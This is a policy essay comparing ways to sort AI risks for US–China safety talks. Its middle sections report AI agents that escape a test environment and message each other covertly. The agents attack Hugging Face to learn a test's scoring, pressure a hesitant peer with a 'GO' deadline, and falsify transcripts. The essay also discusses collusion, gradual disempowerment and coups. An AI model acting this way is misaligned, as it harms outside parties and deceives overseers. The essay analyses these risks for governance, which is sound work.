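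The channel therefore needs its own small classification scheme, in both Chinese and English. Translating it will also take some work, because "loss of control" will surely be one of the headings, and CISS found that the term has no established definition for AI in Chinese writing.

### Technological safety and application security

Six months after Geneva, two Chinese researchers suggested how to organise the next round. Sun and Zhang (2024), in *AI*, blamed politics for much of the trouble. In their view, American restrictions on Chinese technology had become unavoidable in any official meeting, so talks stalled on sanctions before reaching the risks that both countries share. The two governments also expected different things from the dialogue. Sun and Zhang wanted a clearer agenda, set in advance, with two categories:

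- **Technological safety** covers risks at the technical level, such as algorithmic bias, weaknesses in models and the effects of very rapid development. Under this heading the two sides would discuss how to make AI reliable, controllable and explainable, and how to keep control of much more advanced systems.
- **Application security** covers malicious or improper use by non-state actors, social changes such as unemployment, and risks that arise between states, including military AI and incompatible rules.

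This division closely resembles the first version of TC260's framework, published two months earlier, which divided risks into inherent and application risks. But TC260 then listed AI that escapes human control as an application risk, while Sun and Zhang treat control as a technical subject, which would have engineers discuss it.

The second category is less practical because it covers risks as different as terrorism, layoffs of translators and the use of AI by air forces. Sun and Zhang divide it into three parts for this reason, but the parts have little in common except that none is mainly a fault in the technology. A government could hardly send one delegation competent in all three. The English headings would also lose some of their contrast in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

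Their suggestions about procedure may be more useful than the categories. They want officials to work through specific scenarios and cases from each country's regulation, which would move the conversation away from complaints about the other side. They also want Track II experts to meet before each official round to find out where the two sides agree, and again afterwards to review it.

### Only risks that engineers can work on

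MacCarthy and Schonander, writing after the May 2026 summit, would limit the talks to far fewer subjects. They would include a risk if both governments recognise it, it is narrowly defined, and experts can approach it as a technical problem. Their first list consists of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

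For each risk, the experts would compare how they test for it before a model's release and how they reduce it. Methods for reducing risk include alignment, which here means getting a model to do what its users intend, and control techniques that keep a model inside a safe environment. So although MacCarthy and Schonander leave loss of control off the list of risks, they include much of the work on preventing it.

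They insist that the dialogue should not be a negotiation. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country adopts a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard wise, regardless of what the other does. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each would have followed it anyway.

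Other American specialists want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, hopes for agreements that place some limits on AI development in China and modest limits in the United States. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests the two governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, once regular contact has built some trust.

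Their agenda excludes several subjects, including export controls and Chinese access to the strongest American models. They would also forbid the United States to use the talks to press China to give up open models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies. Experts could still discuss how to make open models more secure, a problem that nobody has solved.

That last distinction shows the limits of the rule. If the experts conclude that no safeguard in a downloadable model can withstand a determined user, their finding would be technical, but it would immediately raise the question of whether anyone should release the most dangerous models for download. Negotiators can postpone that question, but the experts' work may raise it again.

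The risk of cyberattacks is also partly political, even when it is labeled "technical." Testing whether a model can break into a computer is an engineering task, but both governments have agencies that break into computers, and a delegation may want its rival to know as little as possible about that work.

### What Xiao thinks is feasible

Xiao's September 2026 proposal is broader. Xiao uses three categories from the *International AI Safety Report* and considers what the two governments could do under each.

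Xiao thinks it is best to start with misuse by non-state actors, first cyberattacks and biological misuse. The governments could agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure deserve special protection, and on voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. They could also make their systems for watermarking AI-generated content compatible, and cooperate against deepfakes and fraud. Experts already discuss many of these ideas in unofficial meetings, so Xiao thinks the remaining obstacles are mostly political. One suggestion is that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.

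For malfunctions, Xiao proposes a different kind of cooperation, a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, pre-release tests, incident reports and release practices. Researchers would need places to meet, perhaps online or in third countries, where joining a good-faith discussion would not put their future travel or their employers at risk.

For what the *International AI Safety Report* calls systemic risks, Xiao suggests protecting children and helping workers and schools adapt. These may be the least politically sensitive subjects and so the easiest way to show goodwill. That seems plausible for children's safety, since sharing lessons about companion chatbots gives neither military an advantage. But American officials have said little about these subjects when discussing the agenda, and the model testers who would attend the other sessions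 know little about retraining workers.

Xiao's "misuse by nonstate actors" is narrower than the *International AI Safety Report*'s category of malicious use, which includes harm done by governments. The cyberattacks that a Chinese state-sponsored group carried out with Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 are malicious use under the report's definition but fall outside Xiao's category. Bessent also left out misuse by governments in May, as the British hosts had at Bletchley Park.

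However, Xiao's own remedies extend beyond the narrower category. Criminals and terrorists will not follow a voluntary list of forbidden cyber activities, so the list would mainly restrain governments. Governments are also the ones able to promise not to attack hospitals and power stations. Negotiators who took the heading literally would have to drop both proposals, which are among its most promising.

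### Where biological weapons go

AI help with biological weapons is a good test of the three proposals, because hardly anyone disputes that the two governments should discuss it.

| Subject | Sun and Zhang | MacCarthy and Schonander | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with biological weapons | Not named; fits application security | On the first list, as a model risk | Misuse by non-state actors |
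| Unreliable answers | Technological safety | On the first list, if they could wreck critical infrastructure | Malfunction |
| Loss of control | Technological safety | Not listed as a risk, but alignment and control techniques are included | Not named; fits malfunction |
| Biased hiring | Technological safety | Not on the first list | Not mentioned |
| Job losses | Application security | Not on the first list | Systemic risk |
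| Military AI | Application security | Not on the first list | No category |
| Export controls | Treated as an obstacle to talks | Excluded | No new ones just before a round |

Sun and Zhang never mention biological weapons. A terrorist who used a chatbot to make a biological weapon would be a malicious non-state actor, so this would fall under application security. For such threats, they suggest promoting good values, passing laws and adding technical limits. A government would probably send police, lawyers and some engineers to a session on this topic. A state's own weapons programme would fit better under their heading for military AI.

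MacCarthy and Schonander ask whether a model makes such a weapon easier to create or use, whoever the user is. That question suits specialists in biology and model testing, and the answer for a given model is much the same whether a terrorist or an army asks for help. Their category can therefore include dangerous capabilities that a state might use, without anyone having to name the state.

Xiao names biological misuse as a starting point but proposes no specific measure against it. The detailed proposals under misuse concern cyberattacks, false content and fraud. Testing models before release, which would help most with biological weapons, appears under malfunctions, although a model that correctly explains how to grow a virus is not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. If the two governments set up one working group for each of Xiao's categories, the people worried about biological weapons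 could end up in a different group from the people who test models for that risk.

The model-level approach has the clearest advantage here, at least for a first meeting, because the delegations would know whom to send and what to compare. It would work less well for stopping an actual attack, which also depends on DNA suppliers and the police, so a fuller discussion would need to include them.

### Signs of common ground

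Siddiqui and colleagues, in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), looked for shared concerns in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. They analysed the documents in the original languages, using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, and compared the risks they recognised and the governance methods they favoured. The areas of strong or moderate overlap included concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for involving many groups in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety.

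This is useful evidence about where talks could begin, but it measures what institutions write, not what their officials will agree to. Two documents can also use the same word for different requirements, a problem that an Indian company reported with "transparency" at the Geneva meeting in July 2026. The study also predates the agent break-outs and the official talks of 2026, which have probably changed both governments' priorities.

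More recent American and Chinese statements overlap on other points. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum that, by Xiao's account, stress cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and malicious use. A month later, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi urged countries to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. The conference chair's statement called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks that abuse AI. Bessent's phrase about human judgment also resembles Xi's about human control.

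The United States and China have sometimes agreed on a principle without agreeing to act on it. Hours before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the summit, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. By November Trump was speaking of minimum guardrails, though he also said he would not allow strong regulation.

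Fraud may be the most neglected opportunity, since only Xiao's proposal among the three mentions it. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation between the two countries against telecommunications and online fraud had produced results and could go further. Fraud and scams also make up a large share of recorded AI misuse. Voice cloning would be a natural addition to the work police in both countries already do against fraud.

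Unreliable systems are the easiest subject to justify on this evidence. They fit all three proposals, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that institutions in both countries worry about them. Talks limited to reliability would probably go smoothly, but they would leave out the attacks and escapes that led the governments to resume talks.

### Talking about safety without helping a rival

Guest and Williams worry that unofficial talks may reveal how to build stronger models. That concern applies at least as much to talks involving officials who know state secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details.

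Some topics that MacCarthy and Schonander want to include would not meet that condition. Alignment is the clearest example, because better alignment methods often also make a model more useful.

Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are also difficult to share in full. Suppose testers give a planning task to two groups of beginners, one with a model's help and one without, and compare the results. They could tell a foreign government how many people took part, how long they had and how the testers scored the answers. The questions are more sensitive because they would show which steps the testers think are hardest for someone building a weapon. Results for an unreleased model would also show a rival how far the model's developer had got.

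The delegations could therefore discuss how to design tests while keeping the questions and many of the results secret. This could help a government that has never run such a study avoid obvious mistakes, such as testing a model only in English or giving beginners too little time. But each side would have to rely on the other's account of what its models can do.

Reliability raises fewer of these worries. If a model gives wrong instructions to the operators of a water system, describing the error doesn't usually help anyone build a better weapon. But an operator might not want to tell a foreign government which of its water systems are easy to disrupt.

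### The case for a narrow agenda, and what it omits

The best evidence for a narrow technical agenda is the Geneva meeting on AI, which political subjects came to dominate. Narrower subjects also attract wider domestic support. McGuire wants tighter export controls on China but still favours talks limited to AI safety, so a government can restrict chip exports and continue the talks.

The events of November 2026 partly support this. On November 16, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, the kind of step Xiao advised against. Xi still met Trump three days later and called for more coordination on AI safety. But the leaders had many other reasons to meet. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round, so nobody can yet say that technical talks survived the new restrictions.

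The main opposing argument comes from Sun and Zhang, who consider it contradictory for the United States to talk about cooperation on AI while trying to hold back Chinese technology. They think this makes China less willing to reach results. Chinese officials would still have export controls in mind even if the agenda left them out. The September summit started the dialogue but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

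American officials also bring the rivalry into the talks. In September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Someone who believes this has good reason to withhold any safety method that might help a Chinese laboratory. The rivalry therefore limits how much the experts can say about the subjects on the agenda, even though it is excluded from the agenda itself.

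A narrow agenda would also do little about the race between the two countries. Engineers from both countries could agree on an excellent test for dangerous abilities, but a company whose model failed it might still release the model because a foreign competitor was about to release its own. MacCarthy and Schonander postpone limits on releases until there is more trust. That is realistic, but until then the talks would address faults in models without addressing the pressure on companies to ignore them.

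Military AI is the other large omission, and leaders have announced their most specific commitments on it. The 2024 statement concerned nuclear weapons, and the result Bessent reported from Shenzhen concerned military decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander could answer that such statements fit their idea of parallel action and should come from presidents, who can make them without a technical working group.

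The wording from Shenzhen suggests that presidents need technical experts. Bessent first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions", then in "major" military actions and operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. It is also unclear whether a soldier with five seconds to approve a computer's suggestion counts as "involved". Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions only human control over AI in general, not armies.

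The official arrangements also have little of the separation MacCarthy and Schonander want. The first session took place within the trade consultations, and the Treasury secretary, who speaks for the American side, also comments on tariffs and chips. This gives the two sides a regular place to meet, but makes it easy for either to offer a safety measure in exchange for a trade concession.

On balance, the narrow list is the better agenda for government technical experts, because they can compare tests without first settling the rivalry between their countries. But it leaves out major risks between the two countries, and the governments should have somewhere else to discuss the AI race and military AI. China already treats the bilateral talks as one part of a larger effort. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026),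 its foreign ministry has said that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. However, the UN scientific panel's mandate doesn't cover military matters. The experts from Brookings and Tsinghua can discuss export controls or autonomous weapons without committing either government, then tell officials which questions are ready for an official meeting.

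## Risks that fall between the categories or outside them

Any agenda for American and Chinese engineers would have to cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. The organisers would also have to decide whether to invite people who train models, people who study groups of agents, or people who know how companies manage risk. The answer depends on whether risks are sorted by level, by cause, or by the UN panel's seven domains. These three schemes do no better with several other risks that governments have good reason to discuss, and the cases below test all three.

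### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of the agents got out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. An oversight in the test had made many agents' task impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

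One can blame the model for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that training had reinforced attempts to probe and get around the limits of the test environment, which may have made the model more likely to do the same later. An internal research model carried out most of the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the METR inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. That comparison is weak evidence about the models' characters, though, because OpenAI may not have run them in equal numbers.

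Another possible cause is how the agents affected each other. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. They also adopted each other's goals. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this pressure.

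One can also blame OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had also weakened the models' safeguards for the test. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

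Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether a harm would still have happened if one party had behaved differently. Here it doesn't identify a single responsible party, because different training, better isolation of the agents or a decision to stop in June could each have prevented the attack. There may also be a structural cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. When three competitors have the same problem, the cause is probably something they share, such as their training methods or their hurry.

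Under a scheme based on level, the attack would probably be a model-level risk, since the developer trained the fault in and could try to train it out. Under a scheme based on cause, it would be a malfunction. Both classifications are defensible, but neither covers the staff who let the test go on. In the UN panel's scheme, the attack belongs partly under security and partly under management and governance.

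The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a separate brief on the attack in September. Its press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. It considers it a graver problem that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The attack comes much closer to meeting this definition than the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*.

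Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects a tested remedy, corporate liability. Salvaggio (2026) made a similar complaint nearly three months earlier in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. Salvaggio points out that the panel's July report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop it, although one line of the report names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

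The criticism is partly right. The panel did mention the careless security, but it ranked the company's conduct below the model's, which affects who has to act. Governments will pay for research if the problem is misalignment, whereas they can use courts and inspectors now if it is negligence. But nobody would learn from a fine how to train an agent that obeys its instructions, so it is also necessary to treat the problem as misalignment.

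The available evidence favours the technical reading largely because of the outside investigation's limited scope, rather than the reading's merits. Greenblatt explains that, under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators studied only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not assess how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had investigated the attack, so an official who reads only their findings will learn much more about the agents than about the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants later inquiries to ask which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes.

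### Agents that are each safe alone

The agents at Hugging Face were breaking rules, but harm can also come from agents that all do exactly what they should. Suppose 100,000 homes each have a battery and an agent that charges it when electricity is cheapest. If each battery draws 5 kilowatts, the agents will add 500 megawatts of demand at the same moment, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. That could cause a blackout, even though each agent saved its owner money as instructed.

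*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses an electricity grid as one of its two main scenarios. The paper examines patterns such as herding by trading agents, unspoken collusion over prices, and forms of communication that nobody designed. Such behaviour is "emergent", meaning it arises from the interaction and cannot be deduced from any single component. A system can therefore behave badly even when every component behaves well. The scenarios are exploratory, so they show how harm could arise but not how likely it is.

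The work that Darius and colleagues consider closest to their own is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond and colleagues published in 2025. It distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same aim get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different aims do damage as they compete. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when the pricing agents of rival shops all learn to keep prices high.

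None of this is model-level by the cause test, because no model has a fault. Sorting by level therefore groups it with societal risks such as unemployment, even though a labour economist may know nothing about power grids. Sorting by cause works better if the scheme includes structural risk, since replacing one battery agent would not reduce the danger. The three categories of the *International AI Safety Report* fit less well, because there is no malice and each agent operates as its user intended. The report's chapter on reliability covers errors that spread from one agent to another, but here no agent has made an error.

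The UN panel notes in one line of its governance domain that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that emerge among many agents (United Nations). A reader interested in electricity or markets may never reach that line.

The main loss is that nobody has to test the agents together. Each company can show that its own product is safe, but no company sells the combination. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) partly fills this gap. Its companion report on agents makes "Multi-Agent Stability" one of ten principles and places it under testing and deployment. Testing every combination is still infeasible, because even 1,200 agents can form 719,400 pairs, not counting larger groups.

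### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their societies without any AI system rebelling. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers and customers, and a culture needs people to make and share things. If AI does most of this work, institutions can neglect people's wishes with little harm to themselves, even if the constitution stays the same.

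Each loss of human influence can also make the next one easier. A company that no longer depends on its staff can use its profits to lobby for laws that suit it. A government that gets its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to voters who object. The managers and ministers may all be acting reasonably, since anyone who keeps slower human workers falls behind.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's votes and property at the same time, so people who noticed they were losing control might be unable to use either to keep it. States that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison, because they also depend less on their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway is a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change. The mechanism is plausible, but the outcome is far from certain.

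This is a societal risk by level, and it is structural by cause because no model fails and no one misuses anything. Both labels are correct, but they are so broad that an official can do almost nothing with them. The *International AI Safety Report* comes closer to a useful label with its idea of passive loss of control, which it partly discusses under human autonomy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, which helps because an emergency switch is of little use against a change that takes thirty years.

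The UN panel's domains split the process into parts: jobs fall under the economy, elections under democracy, and dependence on chatbots under personal autonomy. Specialists in each domain could find a modest problem and miss that the problems make each other worse. The panel concedes that the evidence on individual and collective effects consists of "snapshots" and doesn't show how those effects accumulate over time.

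### Power in the hands of governments and AI companies

Someone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of thousands of people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. A leader whose drones, surveillance and government offices ran on AI would need far fewer people. Power can also concentrate lawfully, if one company's models become so much better than the rest that governments cannot do without them. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates that the UN panel cites. The panel warns that concentration in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

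The *International AI Safety Report* defines malicious use without regard to who is responsible, so a deliberate seizure of power would count. In practice, British and American officials have, like Xiao, limited the category to "non-state actors", which excludes governments. Even without that limit, a government that tracks its critics will say it is keeping public order, and other governments may not want to contradict it in a meeting. If a company becomes dominant by selling a better product, that is neither misuse nor malfunction.

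Sorting risks by level can make the risk of an AI-assisted coup harder to see. A model that reliably follows its user's orders passes the usual tests but is also the most useful for a coup. Progress against malfunctions could therefore increase this risk, unless someone also decides whose orders a model should refuse.

Official reports contain little on concentration of power. In a foreword to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the report reviews "concentration of power", but its table of contents has no heading for the subject. The UN panel discusses concentration in several places, but mostly as a question of who has access to AI. Since the largest listed companies don't mention the risk either, someone other than governments and companies will probably have to put it on an agenda.

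### A malfunction that another state takes for an attack

Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a ministry's computers in another, though nobody ordered it to. The ministry knows only that the intrusion came from a rival. Xiao warns that under strategic distrust, governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and that an accident could trigger retaliation.

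The attack on Hugging Face shows how long it can take to identify the AI model behind an attack. When the company announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that a system of AI agents was responsible but not which model powered it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after they had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. It took that long even though the two companies had no quarrel, and armies in a similar position might have to decide how to respond within hours.

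Even an ordinary software flaw can be taken for a hostile act. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. The word "backdoor" usually suggests a hidden way into a system that someone created on purpose, but an American engineer might call the same weakness a bug.

A phone call from the rival would help, though perhaps less than one might hope. Suppose officials believe that 10% of such break-ins are accidents. An innocent rival would always call to explain, and a guilty one would make the same call one time in five. After the call, the officials should revise their estimate:

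P(accident, given the call) = (0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

They would still think an attack more likely. To persuade them otherwise, the rival would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as the agents' own records, but those may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making a command appear to do something else. This happened only in small trials, but an official deciding whether to retaliate would want to know that agents can falsify their records.

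Sorting by level makes the case a model-level fault at first, but leaves no place for relations between two states. Sorting by cause makes it a malfunction followed by a structural problem, because distrust and haste turn a repairable error into a crisis. The UN panel could discuss the break-in under security but would have to stop where the armies become involved. Whichever label the organisers choose, they are likely to invite people who repair models and forget those who decide how to respond. Xiao suggests emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and notes that the experts who understand these failures mostly work outside government, while officials have the authority to act.

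### Subjects that a scheme excludes from the start

Some risks are missing because a scheme's designers chose not to cover them. The main examples are risks from military AI and from narrow systems, which perform one kind of task.

| Scheme | Stated scope | Military AI | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | AI in the non-military domain | Excluded by the General Assembly's resolution | Covered, but not the main topic |
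| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | No section of its own | Outside the stated scope |
| "Systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act | The most capable general-purpose models | Excluded where a system serves only military, defence or national security purposes | Not covered here, though the Act's rules for high-risk uses may apply |
| Critch and Russell's tree | Harm to society at large | Covered, as state weaponisation | Covered, as in the flash crash |

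The academic scheme is the only one in the table with a category for military uses of AI. Their omission from the official documents is understandable, since states that refuse to discuss their weapons might otherwise refuse to take part at all. But it also means the UN panel can study biological weapons work by terrorists and not by armies.

The *International AI Safety Report* excludes narrow systems from its stated scope, although some are already harming people. At an American school, a detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and a student was handcuffed. The detector falls outside the report's scope because it does only one job, a distinction that probably matters little to the student.

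Unreleased models are another gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models it classes as having systemic risk to report serious incidents. As The Next Web points out, these duties begin only when a model is placed on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The duty might still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the incident. A rule meant for products can therefore miss a model before release, when its developer knows least about it and has deliberately weakened its safeguards.

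### The cases side by side

In the table, "structural" belongs to the older division into misuse, malfunction and structural risk.

| Case | By level | By cause | UN panel's domains | What is easily lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Model | Malfunction | Security; governance | The company's decisions and the agents' effect on each other |
| Agents that are each safe alone | Society | Structural | Governance | A duty to test the agents together |
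| Gradual disempowerment | Society | Structural | Economy; democracy; autonomy | The way one loss of influence leads to another |
| Seizure or concentration of power | Application or society | Malicious use if deliberate, otherwise structural | Democracy; governance | Governments and AI companies as possible culprits |
| Malfunction taken for an attack | Model at first, then no clear level | Malfunction, then structural | Security, up to the military limit | The decision to retaliate |
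| An army's autonomous weapons | Application | Disputed, since each side calls its own use defence | Excluded | The whole subject |
| Faulty weapons detector in a school | Application | Malfunction | Covered only in passing | Attention, because the system is not advanced |

### Why some omissions are reasonable

Every scheme has to leave out some risks. A list that gave equal space to school detectors, power grids and coups would be useless for planning a two-day meeting. Both the UN panel and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they omit some.

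This defence works if another forum takes up what the first one drops. The UN panel takes up bias and privacy, and separate arms-control talks cover autonomous weapons. The defence is weaker for concentrated power, which Bengio and colleagues no longer give its own section and the panel treats only briefly. It fails for a malfunction that leads to a military crisis, because a body that may discuss only the malfunction cannot examine how it becomes dangerous.

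### Repairs and their costs

One solution is to give each risk several labels. Chin uses seven: whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI succeeded or failed at its task, whether people or AI caused the harm, whether one agent or many took part, whether the causal path was simple or full of feedback, whether outsiders suffered, and whether the harm was a direct or a later effect. By these labels, the attack on Hugging Face was an unintended harm by many capable AI agents, with feedback among them and direct damage to an outsider. This description is far more informative than "malfunction", but it still leaves out the company, because Chin's label for who caused the harm allows only people, AI or both.

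The drawback of Chin's scheme is its complexity. Its seven labels allow 192 combinations, and people will disagree about which ones apply. If two officials agree on each label 85% of the time, independently of the other labels, they will agree on all seven only about 32% of the time. Chin calls earlier categories of catastrophic risk fairly subjective, but some of Chin's own labels are debatable too. For example, Chin describes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with those directly involved, but an epidemic would also harm many people who weren't.

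Another solution is to describe how a risk unfolds instead of naming its type. Chin lists a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws the steps between them. When a malfunction is mistaken for an attack, for example, the hazard is an agent that can break into computers, the event is an intrusion into a rival's ministry, and the consequence is retaliation. This makes it clear that a contact point belongs between the event and the consequence. The method works best for risks that begin in one category and end in another.

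It is also slow, because each diagram covers one scenario and someone has to choose which scenarios are worth diagramming. A detailed diagram of the path to a biological weapon might help someone who wanted to build one. Choosing where a diagram starts also raises the old dispute again. Chin usually starts with what a model can do, which suits weapons, but a diagram of the Hugging Face attack that started there would omit the warning in May. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to diagram, because its causes feed back into one another.

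The easiest fix is to keep a permanent place for risks that fit none of the categories. Chin cites an earlier scheme for AI agents that includes "harms yet to be identified". A meeting could reserve an hour for such risks. Similarly, the General Assembly lets the UN panel issue briefs on new issues between its annual reports, which is how the panel could respond to the attack on Hugging Face within about ten weeks.

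A place on the agenda doesn't provide experts, money or anyone with a duty to act, so an awkward subject could stay there for years. Somebody also has to choose the subjects. Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel chose this attack for its first brief rather than another incident. A government that would rather not discuss its own surveillance could use the time to discuss a rival's faulty chatbot instead.
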